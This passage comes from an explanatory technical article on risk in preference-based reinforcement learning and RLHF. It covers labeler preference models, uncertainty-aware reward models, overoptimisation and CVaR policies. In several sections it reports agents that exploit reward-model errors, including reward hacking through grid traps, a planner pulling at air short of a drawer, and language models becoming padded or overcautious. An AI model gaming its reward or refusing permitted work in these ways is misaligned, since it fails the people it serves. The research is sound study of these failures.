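A small gamble from the same paper shows why the choice of preference model matters for risk. A safe action pays 0. A risky one either wins a prize or loses 10 points, with equal probability, so it is worth taking only if the prize exceeds 10. Labelers who judge partial return without error rank winning above the safe action and the safe action above losing. Their labels are the same whether the prize is 9 or 11, even though the best action is different. Labelers who judge regret prefer the risky action at 11, even after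 watching it lose, and the safe action at 9, even after watching the risky one win. Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited supply of regret-based labels always determines which policies are best. But these labelers have to know which action is best before they can label it, so they do much of the hard work that would otherwise fall to the algorithm.

To find out which model describes real people, Knox and colleagues taught volunteers a delivery game. A van crosses a grid, losing 1 or 2 points per move depending on the road surface. It gains 50 points at its destination and loses 50 if it hits a sheep. Fifty people supplied 1,812 usable comparisons. The researchers scored each model by its average $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability it gave to the choice the person made.

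| Model | Average −log P | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The regret model predicts people's preferences better than the other model, though neither predicts them well. When labels were scarce, reward models that assumed regret also led to nearly optimal policies more often. With plenty of labels, both assumptions led to nearly optimal policies.

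However, every move in the delivery game has a fixed result, so the experiment cannot separate people who judge the van's decisions from people who judge how promising its position is at the end of the clip. It provides good evidence that people look beyond the visible reward, but little about how they treat bad luck.

Some researchers avoid the problem by showing labelers whole episodes, as in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025). If both episodes start in the same situation and the environment is deterministic, partial return and regret give the same labels. On the headland the labels would still differ, because whether an episode ends in a fall or a safe crossing depends partly on chance.

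### Beliefs about the agent's skill

A labeler can know the odds for a perfect agent and still give bad feedback for a less capable one. Dandekar and colleagues' main example is a car that can drive along a cliff edge or take a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a car that steers precisely and keeps doing so after the clip shown to labelers ends. If labelers assume such a car and choose the cliff road, but training produces a worse driver, the car may go over the edge. If they instead choose the inland road because they assume a poor driver, a car that learns to drive well will take longer than necessary.

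The best beliefs for a labeler to hold are therefore the ones that lead to the best policy the agent can actually learn from the clips, which may fall well short of perfect play. Call that policy $\pi^*_{\text{post}}$. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the value that the ideal beliefs give to one action in one situation and the value that the labeler gives it. If $\pi_\delta$ is the policy trained on this labeler's choices, then

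$$J(\pi_\delta) \ge J(\pi^*_{\text{post}}) - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

where $J$ is the expected return, as before, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The proof is short. A wrong value for one action can change the agent's choice only in that situation. It does so only if the error exceeds the real difference between the two actions, so each wrong choice costs at most $\delta$. Even if the agent were in that situation at every step, the discounted number of visits would be $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$.

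Suppose the agent on the headland falls on 30% of short crossings, which makes the short route worth 70 points, but labelers think it falls on 10% and value the route at 90. Then $\delta$ is 20. The labelers choose the short route, and the agent loses 10 points per crossing because the long route is worth 80. The bound can be very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it permits a loss of up to 2,000 points because the formula allows for a hundred visits, although the agent chooses a route only once.

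The result also rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that each clip shows a single step, that labelers follow the belief-based model without error, and that the agent stores a separate choice for every situation. It also assumes that training produces a policy that obeys every label and never acts at random. Dandekar and colleagues derive a version for noisy labels, but not one for neural networks, where changing behaviour in one situation affects behaviour in others.

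When there are several disagreements, $\delta$ is replaced with the largest one. That seems too optimistic by a factor of two when labelers overrate one action and underrate its alternative. If they rate the short route 6 points too high and the long route 6 points too low, the combined error of 12 points can reverse a real 10-point advantage for the long route.

A simulation tested the idea on a 7-by-7 grid with a goal and two cliff cells. The agent makes a random move with a fixed probability, which represents all the ways an agent can be clumsy. A simulated labeller assumes a value for that probability, which may be wrong, and uses the belief-based model to compare runs from a set of 100. The table gives the trained agent's average return.

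| Random moves the labeler assumes | Agent makes 0% | Agent makes 10% | Agent makes 30% | Agent makes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | **7.92** | **3.11** | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | **−3.70** | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | **−7.36** |

Bold marks the best result for each agent. When the labeler assumes that a perfectly accurate agent is clumsy, the agent's return drops from 7.92 to between 1.71 and 3.49. The lost reward doesn't make the agent safer, since an agent that never makes a random move can walk beside the cliff without slipping. The clumsiest agent gets −7.36 when the labeler correctly judges how clumsy it is, but −8.45 when the labeler assumes it is perfectly accurate, because it then learns to walk too close to the edge.

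The agent that makes 10% random moves is an exception. It does best, earning 3.11, with a labeler who assumes it makes no random moves, and earns only 1.47 with one who correctly assumes 10%. The 95% confidence intervals are about ±0.15 and ±0.17, so noise in measuring the returns does not explain the difference. The clumsiest agent does worst with a labeler who assumes 10% random moves, even though assuming 0% is further from the truth. Three of the four agents do best with a labeler who assumes their true rate of random moves, which supports the theory only as a rough guide.

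On this grid, underrating the best agent lost between 4.4 and 6.2 points, while treating the clumsiest agent as perfect lost only 1.1. A larger penalty for falling would probably narrow that difference or reverse it.

The researchers built the simulated labellers to follow the belief-based model. To see whether people do anything similar, Dandekar and colleagues ran a study with clips from a driving simulator. One group first watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All showed legal driving, but in each pair one car drove faster and the other more cautiously.

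The researchers recruited 259 people, dropped those who failed the attention checks, and evened out the groups to 46 people each. They averaged each person's answers, using only those given with extremely high confidence. People who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than people who had seen the good driving ($p = 0.015$). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If there were no ties, this means that in roughly two thirds of random pairs with one person from each group, the person who had seen the crash gave the more cautious answers.

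Everyone labelled clips from the same set, so visible reward alone cannot explain the difference in labels. The difference fits the belief-based model, although a crash video might also make people more nervous about driving in general. Written comments from just after the videos support the belief-based explanation, since people who had seen the crash were more critical of this car's skills. The group without a video did not differ significantly from either of the other groups. The study therefore shows that two opposite videos can lead people to give different labels, but not how much either video changes the labels people would ordinarily give.

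### Training and informing labelers

Developers can try to influence labels on purpose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) used the delivery game to test whether people can learn to judge clips by the formula that the training algorithm assumes. The study aimed to change how people turned their wishes into labels without changing the wishes.

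| What the researchers did | People per group | Labels closer to partial return? | Labels closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the quantity with each clip | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught it, then switched to a new game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |

The first method is only a proof of concept, because a developer who could display each clip's partial return or regret would already know the reward function and would not need labels. The second is practical but hard work for the labelers. In the new game, people who had learned to calculate regret reported more trouble concentrating than people who had learned partial return. They also had less room to improve, because untrained people's labels there already matched regret fairly closely.

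Labels that fit the preference formula more closely do not always produce a better agent. After people learned to judge by partial return in the delivery game, their labels produced worse reward models than ordinary labels did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to partial return itself, which can leave the best policy undetermined even when everyone applies it correctly.

Rewording the question takes almost no effort. One group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?", and another saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Reward models trained on either group's labels led to nearly optimal behaviour more often, although only the question about immediate outcomes shifted the labels significantly.

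Only one of these experiments involved chance. It added tunnels that carry the van to a random exit elsewhere on the grid. Taking a tunnel is worth the risk when the van is far from its destination, but not when it is close. With ten people per group, asking about decision-making did not bring labels significantly closer to regret. Asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" did bring them significantly closer, although the researchers had designed that question to draw attention to where the van ended up. There is therefore some evidence that wording affects how people label risky behaviour, but no wording has yet been shown to work reliably.

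Labelers may also judge better if they know more about the agent. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling them about its known limitations, such as a vehicle's unusually wide turning circle, and regularly showing them what the current policy does. The examples have to be representative, because a developer could get more favourable labels for risky driving by hiding the crashes.

Better information has helped labelers compare language model answers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that giving labelers notes on each task and on the qualities to look for improved the resulting reward model by 1.1 points. A full procedure that also gave them search engines and strong language models improved it by 3.2 points. These tools can help labelers spot confident but false answers, which are a common kind of answer that is riskier than it looks.

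Labellers can also explain their choices. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training on reasons as well as choices raised approval of the agents from 33% to 65% in one setting and from 23% to 67% in another. Three people judged the agents without knowing which was which. But training on choices alone with a regularisation term, a standard way to reduce overfitting, reached 68% and 82%. Reasons may therefore be only one of several ways to get the same improvement.

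Instructions influence labels too. For InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI's researchers wrote the labelling guide and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They also tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recounts that they described the result as alignment to their own preferences. Labellers chosen and instructed this way will probably treat risk much as the researchers do.

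Developers could also ask more than one question about the same clips. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting labels based on both partial return and regret, because partial return shows that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while regret shows that buying the ticket was a poor decision. On the headland, partial-return labels would record that a fall is worse than a long walk, and regret labels would record whether the short route is worth the risk.

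## Reward models that mark down what they are unsure of

A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so it overrates some behaviours and underrates others. An agent that seeks the highest learned reward tends to choose the overrated ones. Suppose a planner chooses among 256 equally good plans, and the reward model's errors on them average zero with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring plan is overrated by about 2.8 on average, or 3.2 with 1,000 plans.

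This is how overoptimisation starts. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) explain in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* that a language model's answers usually improve early in training and get worse later. Some of the later answers are padded and repetitive, and others are overcautious. An agent may therefore avoid what people want because the reward model overrates caution, even if nobody tried to make the agent careful.

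A conservative reward model guards against this, but the agent then gives up some reward whenever an uncertain behaviour would have turned out well.

### Harder search, worse results

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) measured how much damage a strong optimiser can do with a reward model that looks accurate. In one task, a simulated robot arm had to open a drawer. Its starting policy, cloned from ten demonstrations, already opened the drawer every time. One of the researchers then compared 300 pairs of clips without knowing which clip had scored higher, and answered "can't tell" for 18% of the pairs. The other choices agreed with the true ranking 97.6% of the time. A reward model trained on these labels predicted held-out labels with 97% accuracy, the highest of any reward model in the study.

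At each step, the planner made 256 noisy variations of the cloned policy's plan, each 20 steps long. It scored them with the reward model and carried out the first action of their weighted average. A gentle search weighted the plans almost equally, while a hard search gave almost all the weight to the top-scoring ones. The planner predicted the arm's movements exactly, so errors in predicting them cannot explain its failures.

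| How the robot chose its actions | True return | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, no search | 898 | 10 of 10 runs |
| Hard search with the true reward | 1,090 | 10 of 10 |
| Gentle search with the learned reward | 851 | 20 of 20 |
| Hard search with the learned reward | 216 | 0 of 20 |

With the learned reward, hard search made the arm pull at the air about 10 cm short of the handle. When Bakshi and Bose kept only the decided pairs and corrected the few wrong labels, the drawer still never opened. When they also put the 55 undecided pairs in the true order, it opened in 6 of 10 runs. The planner chooses among small variations of a single plan, so the reward has to rank near-equals correctly, and those were the pairs that the labeler could not tell apart.

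Accuracy on held-out labels did not predict this. Another reward model for the drawer, trained on 500 simulated labels, was 88% accurate, but its scores for the planner's own candidates had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true returns. Hard search did help in a task where the arm opens a window, raising the return from 295 to between 375 and 392.

Bakshi and Bose also prove how much of an apparent improvement a planner can rely on. Let $\sigma_e$ be the standard deviation of the reward model's errors across the candidate plans. Then, measuring gains from the average candidate,

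$$\text{true gain} \ge \text{estimated gain} - \sigma_e\, s$$

where $s$ measures how unequal the weights are. It is 0 for equal weights and $\sqrt{N/k-1}$ if the planner divides its weight evenly among the best $k$ of $N$ plans. For the single best of 256, $s$ is about 16. If the scores follow a bell curve, the top plan leads the average by about 2.8 standard deviations, so a true gain is certain only if the errors vary less than 18% as much as the scores do. If the planner averages the best 64 plans instead, $s$ falls to 1.7 and the limit rises to 73%. These are worst-case figures, and real errors are usually less unlucky.

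### The robot that had never seen lava

A hand-written reward function can be wrong in the same way as a learned one. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The engineer tests it on a map with only dirt and grass and never thinks about lava. If the robot later meets lava and follows its reward function literally, it may drive straight through.

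Inverse reward design treats the written reward function as evidence of what the engineer wants. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights that the engineer gave to each kind of terrain, and $w$ the weights that the engineer may really have had in mind. A robot that follows $\tilde w$ on the training map visits a certain average number of squares of each kind, written $\tilde\phi$. The method assumes that engineers tend to write reward functions that produce good behaviour on the training map:

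$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \propto e^{\,b\,w\cdot\tilde\phi} \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{e^{\,b\,w\cdot\tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

$b$ measures how good the engineer is at this job, $P(w)$ is the robot's belief before it sees the reward function, and $Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential over all the reward functions the engineer could have written. Since the training map has no lava, the lava count is zero for all of these reward functions, so neither $e^{\,b\,w\cdot\tilde\phi}$ nor $Z(w)$ depends on the weight on lava. The robot learns about dirt and grass but stays exactly as unsure about lava as before.

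It still has to act on that uncertainty. Suppose a lava square might be worth −10, 0 or +10 points with equal probability. The direct path crosses two such squares, and the detour takes six more steps at a cost of 1 point each. A robot that plans with the average value counts lava as 0 and walks through it, just as a literal robot would. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of possible weights and have the robot plan for the worst:

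$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi} \sum_{s_t \in \xi} \min_{w}\; w\cdot\phi(s_t)$$

Here $\xi$ is a path and $\phi(s_t)$ describes the square at step $t$. The robot counts each lava square as −10 and takes the detour. This saves 14 points if lava is that bad. If lava is harmless, the robot loses 6 points on every trip, and if lava is worth +10, the robot loses 26. It also never finds out what lava is worth, because it never steps on any. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava.

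Worst-case planning also needs a sensible zero point. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect a robot that plans with averages, but it can change which option has the best worst case. If one action is set to zero under every possible reward function, a cautious robot chooses that action unless the alternative is better under all of them. In the experiments, the average terrain on the training map worked best as the zero point.

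The researchers tested the method on grid maps where 5% of the squares were lava, and counted how many runs touched any. Robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that took the reward function literally. This was also true when the robots had no lava detector, only 50 sensor readings per square and a reward function fitted to samples of dirt, grass and target. All the robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into one of those three known types. The literal robots did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as the target. Inverse reward design did worse because the classifier's labels are not a linear function of the sensor readings, which made it harder to find a linear reward function that matched the behaviour planned on the classified map.

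### Four ways to combine several reward models

A common way to measure uncertainty in learned rewards is to train several reward models, called an *ensemble*, and see how much they disagree. The disagreement can be large even if the models differ only in the randomness of training. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the models gave widely varying scores to one correct answer about who created Superman.

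*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares three ways to combine the scores $r_1, \dots, r_K$ into one reward. The mean $\hat\mu$ is the simplest, but it does not penalize disagreement between the models. If four models correctly score an answer at 1 and a fifth scores it at 11, the mean is 3, and the policy can still exploit the fifth model's error. The minimum overrates an answer only if every model does. The third reward, $\hat\mu - \lambda\hat\sigma^2$, subtracts a multiple of the scores' variance from their mean.

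A *lower confidence bound* subtracts a multiple of the standard error instead. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, calculate it without an ensemble. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features $\phi$ of the prompt and answer. With $n$ comparisons, the bound is

$$\hat r - q\sqrt{\frac{\phi^\top S^2 \phi}{n}}$$

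where $\hat r$ is the estimated reward, $S^2$ measures how uncertain the fitted weights are, and $q$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The formula subtracts most from answers with features that the comparisons say little about.

Suppose a user asks a language model about a medicine. Labelers usually prefer an answer that names a dose, so it has a mean score of 2.0, but the reward model is unsure of it and the standard deviation is 1.0. A plain answer that refers the user to the leaflet has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the rules give these rewards:

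| Rule | Preferred answer | Plain answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| Lowest of five models, on average | 0.84 | 1.27 |
| Mean minus the variance (λ = 1) | 1.00 | 1.46 |
| Mean minus 1.96 standard deviations | 0.04 | 1.11 |

All three cautious rules reverse the order, but this result depends on their settings. With two reward models, the minimum would still favour the preferred answer on average, but with three or more it favours the plain one. The variance rule reverses the order once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.52. That threshold depends on the scale of the scores. If every score were ten times as large, the variances would be a hundred times as large, and the order would reverse at 0.052.

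Ensembles take extra memory and computation, since every reward model may be a large language model. For this reason, *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) estimates uncertainty from a single model. Ensembles also work with DPO, which has no separate reward model. In DPO, an answer's implied score is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference policy. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) adjusts the implied scores from several trained policies to a common zero point for each prompt, then takes the lowest.

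### One formula behind three of the rules

The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty look like separate inventions, but Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. Let $p$ be the probability distribution that describes what the reward of an answer might be. Imagine an adversary who can replace $p$ with a worse distribution $Q$, but has to pay $\beta$ for every unit of KL divergence between the two. The effective reward $\tilde r$ is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

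$$\tilde r = \min_Q \big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}$$

To solve this, take the distribution $Q^*$ that is proportional to $p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}$, which shifts probability towards low rewards. Writing out the divergences shows that every $Q$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p) = \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,Q^*) - \beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

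The first term on the right is never negative and is zero when $Q = Q^*$, so the minimum is

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

For a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $e^{-r/\beta}$ is $e^{-\mu/\beta + \sigma^2/(2\beta^2)}$. The formula then becomes

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

This is the variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$. A very large $\beta$ prevents the adversary from changing anything, so the effective reward is the mean. When $\beta$ is close to zero, the adversary can make changes without penalty, and the effective reward is the lowest score in the ensemble.

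For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues suggest using the same $\beta$ as in the KL penalty on the policy, which leaves developers one fewer setting to tune, but the two values need not be equal. The next table applies the method to the question about the medicine. Its last two columns show how often the trained policy gives the preferred answer if the reference policy gives each answer half the time.

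| β | Effective reward, preferred | Effective reward, plain | Preferred answer given, no caution | Preferred answer given, with caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.46 | 73% | 28% |
| 0.96 | 1.48 | 1.48 | 63% | 50% |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.49 | 56% | 53% |

The two answers have equal effective reward at $\beta = 0.96$. At $\beta = 0.5$, caution needlessly reduces the average reward from 1.87 to 1.64 if the original means were correct. More labels can recover this loss. If they halve the standard deviation of the preferred answer and leave its mean unchanged, its effective reward at $\beta = 0.5$ rises to 1.75, which is again higher than the other answer's. Labels would not help in the same way if the doubt came from outcome risk, such as a dose that harms one patient in ten.

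The bell-curve approximation can be badly wrong when the reward models split into groups that disagree. Suppose eight of ten models score an answer at 3 and the other two score it at −2. At $\beta = 5$, the exact formula gives 1.52 and the approximation gives 1.56. At $\beta = 0.5$, the exact value is −1.2, but the approximation gives −2.4, which is lower than any of the ten scores. The approximation also needs a good estimate of the variance. With five reward models, the standard error of that estimate is about 71%, so the preferred answer's effective reward at $\beta = 0.5$ could easily come out at 0.3 or 1.7 instead of 1.0.

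Uncertainty alone does not imply that an agent should be cautious. Hahami and colleagues show that without the adversary, a Bayesian version of the same problem gives

$$\tilde r = +\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]$$

which *adds* $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$ for a bell curve. At $\beta = 0.5$, the preferred answer would then score 3.0 and the plain one 1.54. The argument for the minus sign is that an optimiser which seeks out overestimates does much the same damage as an adversary. That is convincing for the drawer-opening robot, but less so for an agent that makes only a few mild choices near its training data.

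### What caution cost in experiments

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reports one of the largest drops in score. The method divides the estimated value $\mu$ of an action by a number that grows with the uncertainty. With the settings used in the experiments, the result is

$$\frac{\mu}{1 + \sigma_m + \sigma_h}$$

where $\sigma_m$ is the disagreement among five value estimates and $\sigma_h$ is the disagreement among three labelers. If both are 0.5, a value of 4 shrinks to 2. The formula makes sense only for positive values, since a value of −4 would improve to −2.

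The agent moved around a grid towards a goal worth 10 points and lost 0.1 points per step. Traps on the way gave 4 points per visit, although the true objective penalised them.

| | Ordinary agent | Discounting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Large grid: observed reward | 165.87 | 1.23 |
| Large grid: trap visits in the last 100 episodes | 4,289.5 | 274 |
| Smaller grid: observed return | 57.8 | 9.1 |
| Smaller grid: true return | −19.8 | −4.0 |

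On the large grid, the agent gave up 99% of its observed reward and visited traps 94% less often. On the smaller grid, its observed reward fell by 48.7, but its true return rose by 15.8. A developer who looked only at observed reward would have picked the wrong agent in both cases.

It is less clear whether the discounting agent reached the goal. Episodes in the small-grid training lasted at most 40 steps, and 40 steps subtracted exactly 4 points. The agent's true return of −4.0 is therefore what it would get by wandering until time ran out. Yet its observed return of 9.1 is close to what an agent would get for reaching the goal. Singha gives the gap between observed and true return as 3.2, although the reported averages differ by 13.1. Another table lists 141 and 10 trap visits for the large grid instead of 4,289.5 and 274. The relative reduction is similar in both tables, so the evidence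 that the agent avoided traps is stronger than the evidence that it reached the goal.

The labelers were also simulated, and one of them gave much noisier ratings at the traps than elsewhere, so high uncertainty marked the dangerous squares by design. On the small grid, an ordinary agent made 16.2 trap visits per episode. Measuring disagreement among labelers and among value estimates, without discounting the reward for either, lowered this only to 13.5. Discounting for labeler disagreement alone lowered it to 9, discounting for value disagreement alone to 4, and discounting for both to about 0.

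Banerjee and colleagues found that a more cautious training method did not measurably lower the average reward. They multiplied the KL penalty for each answer by the variance of its reward, which made it harder for the policy to move towards answers whose reward was uncertain. They trained 80 policies with this method and 80 with the ordinary penalty for each of seven combinations of language model and reward model.

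With GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the average true reward was 0.34 for the cautious policies and 0.31 for the others, which is not a significant difference. However, the risk of ending up worse than the untrained model fell from 29% to 5%. The other six combinations also showed no significant difference in average reward, and the risk fell in all of them. The smallest drop was from 48% to 41%, and the largest was from 36% to 7%.

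Those six were close to ideal conditions for the method. A language model gave each answer a range of possible ratings, the training reward was a random number from that range, and the midpoint served as the true reward. The errors were therefore random and their size was known. The GPT-2 test was more realistic, using an ensemble of ten reward models for training and a separate, larger reward model for evaluation. The benefit also shrank when the uncertainty varied less between answers, because the method marks all answers down by similar amounts if they are about equally uncertain.

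Liu and colleagues applied caution to *best-of-N* selection, in which a language model writes $N$ answers and a reward model picks one. On 805 prompts, choosing by the lower confidence bound instead of the reward estimate raised the score given by a separate reward model by 0.7% to 2.2%. Caution usually helped in three other versions of best-of-N too, and across all four versions it gave the higher score in 17 of 20 comparisons.

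Cautious selection did little to reduce overoptimisation, however. With ordinary selection, the judge's score peaked at 295 with 40 answers to choose from and fell to 244 with 128. With cautious selection, it fell from 300 to 250.

Bakshi and Bose tried several remedies for the failures of hard search. Their cautious ensemble used the mean score from five reward models minus one standard deviation. Their calibrated search first checks the reward model against 100 correctly ranked pairs of the planner's own candidate plans. The more pairs the reward model misranks, the more evenly the planner weights its candidates. If the reward model does no better than chance, the planner does not search. The table shows true returns.

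| Task and labels | Hard search, one reward model | Hard search, cautious ensemble | Calibrated search | Cloned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, 500 simulated labels | 504 | 801 | 840 | 898 |
| Drawer, 300 human labels | 216 | 261 | 852 | 898 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 simulated labels | 436 | 406 | 959 | 1,111 |
| Two-legged runner, crowd labels | 262 | 295 | 357 | 412 |
| One-legged hopper, crowd labels | 356 | 374 | 539 | 502 |

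The cautious ensemble fixed the failure on the drawer task with simulated labels but hardly helped with human labels, where the drawer opened in only 1 of 10 runs. An ensemble can mark down an error only if its members disagree about it, and reward models trained on the same labels make many of the same mistakes.

Calibrated search was much safer. On the drawer and plate tasks, it succeeded in every run and kept 86–94% of the cloned policy's return. But it usually did worse than not searching, and on the drawer it scored about 240 to 250 points below a planner with the true reward. It also needs a reliable ranking of the 100 pairs. The drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs when the person who had labelled the training data supplied that ranking, compared with all 10 when the other researcher did.

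### The case for caution when the data are fixed

If developers can't collect more labels, there is a mathematical argument for choosing the answer with the highest lower bound. Suppose the true reward $r(a)$ of every answer lies within a distance $w(a)$ of its estimate, and $L(a)$ is the lower end of that range. Let $a^*$ be the best answer and $\hat a$ the one with the highest lower bound. Then

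$$r(a^*) - r(\hat a) \;\le\; r(a^*) - L(\hat a) \;\le\; r(a^*) - L(a^*) \;\le\; 2\,w(a^*)$$

The first step holds because the true reward of $\hat a$ is at least its lower bound, and the second because no answer has a higher lower bound than $\hat a$. This bound on the loss therefore depends only on how precisely the data determine the reward of the *best* answer. An agent that picks the answer with the highest estimated reward has a weaker guarantee, $w(a^*) + w(\hat a)$, which also includes the uncertainty about the answer it picked. If it chooses among hundreds of answers whose rewards are poorly known, it may well pick one because its reward was greatly overestimated.

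Liu and colleagues prove a version of this for best-of-N. Their bound on the average loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so collecting four times as many comparisons halves it. The comparisons must be informative about the features of the best answers, but they need not cover every possible answer equally well. The proof also assumes that the reward is linear in known features and that the model of how labelers choose is correct, and neither assumption is guaranteed to hold for a real reward model.

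The cautious rule may miss a high reward while protecting against a low one, so caution can have the larger possible loss. In the medicine example, the 95% ranges run from 0.04 to 3.96 for the preferred answer and from 1.11 to 1.89 for the plain one. Within these ranges, choosing the plain answer could lose up to 2.85 compared with the alternative, while choosing the preferred answer could lose up to 1.85.

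The agent misses out on the most reward when the best behaviour is absent from the data. Suppose every comparison on the headland showed inland walks. If the cliff path is actually better, $w(a^*)$ is very large, the guarantee is useless and the agent keeps to the inland route.

Bakshi and Bose prove that, when the reward is linear in known features, the number of labels sufficient for safe search grows in proportion to how much more the planner's candidates vary than the labelled clips do. In their experiments, search began to help on the drawer task at around 1,200 simulated labels, but on the plate task even 2,000 were not enough.

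Choosing better clips to label improved the return with fewer labels than adding more clips of the original kind. Bakshi and Bose used half of a 500-label budget on clips of the planner's own behaviour, which raised the return of hard search on the drawer from 504 to 834. Adding the cautious ensemble raised the return to 975, and the drawer opened in all 10 runs. That return is higher than the cloned policy's 898 and about as good as the result from 2,000 labels on the original clips.

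## Policies trained to protect the worst outcomes

Besides marking down uncertain rewards, developers can train the policy to maximise conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst share of outcomes, instead of the mean return. The policy then accepts a lower mean return whenever that improves its worst episodes.

CVaR has a second formula that is easier to train on:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_b \Big\{\, b - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(b - Z,\, 0)\big] \Big\}$$

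Here $b$ is a target, and the expectation is the average shortfall below it. For the short route across the headland at $\alpha$ = 20%, the best target is 100 points. A tenth of crossings miss it by 100, so the average shortfall is 10 and the CVaR is 100 − 10/0.2 = 50. Once the target is fixed, the policy only has to minimise the average shortfall. Ordinary reinforcement learning can do this if the agent tracks how much of the target it still has to earn.

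When developers have only preferences, the returns in this formula come from a reward model, which causes two problems. First, the CVaR of the short route at 10% is just the score of a fall, and comparisons give little information about how bad a fall is. Second, the labels may also reflect people's own attitude to risk. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) points out that CVaR planning does not model this attitude. If labelers have already rated the short route lower because falls frighten them, CVaR penalizes it again.

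### Once per episode or at every step

*Static* CVaR looks at the total return of each episode. *Nested* CVaR works backwards from the end and, at every step, averages the worst share of what could happen next. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) writes it as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[R_0 + \gamma\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[R_1 + \gamma\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[R_2 + \dots]]\big]$$

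Suppose an agent tosses two coins and loses 2 points for each tail. The four equally likely outcomes are losses of 0, 2, 2 and 4 points. The worst half is the 4 and one of the 2s, so the static CVaR at 50% is a loss of 3. The nested version assumes a tail at each toss and gives a loss of 4. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) has an example with the same two values.

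If a single lottery with the same four outcomes decided the total loss, both versions would give 3. Nested CVaR therefore depends on when chance outcomes are revealed as well as on the total. This is awkward for preference training because nested CVaR can rank one policy above another when labelers who judge totals would have no preference between them. *RA-PbRL* (Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues, 2024) describes two such policies, which have the same distribution of total rewards.

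Nested CVaR can also be extremely cautious. In an example from *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021), an agent that uses it at the 10% level accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid a very remote chance of losing 5. Two successive events that each have a 10% chance both occur in only 1% of episodes, but the agent plans as if they were certain.

Nested CVaR is not always stricter than static CVaR, though. On a cliff path with five exposed stretches and a 5% chance of a fall on each, about 23% of crossings end in a fall, so the static CVaR at 20% is 0. The nested version multiplies the 100 points for a safe crossing by 0.75 at each stretch and ends at 24, because it applies the 20% level to each stretch separately instead of to the total risk of falling.

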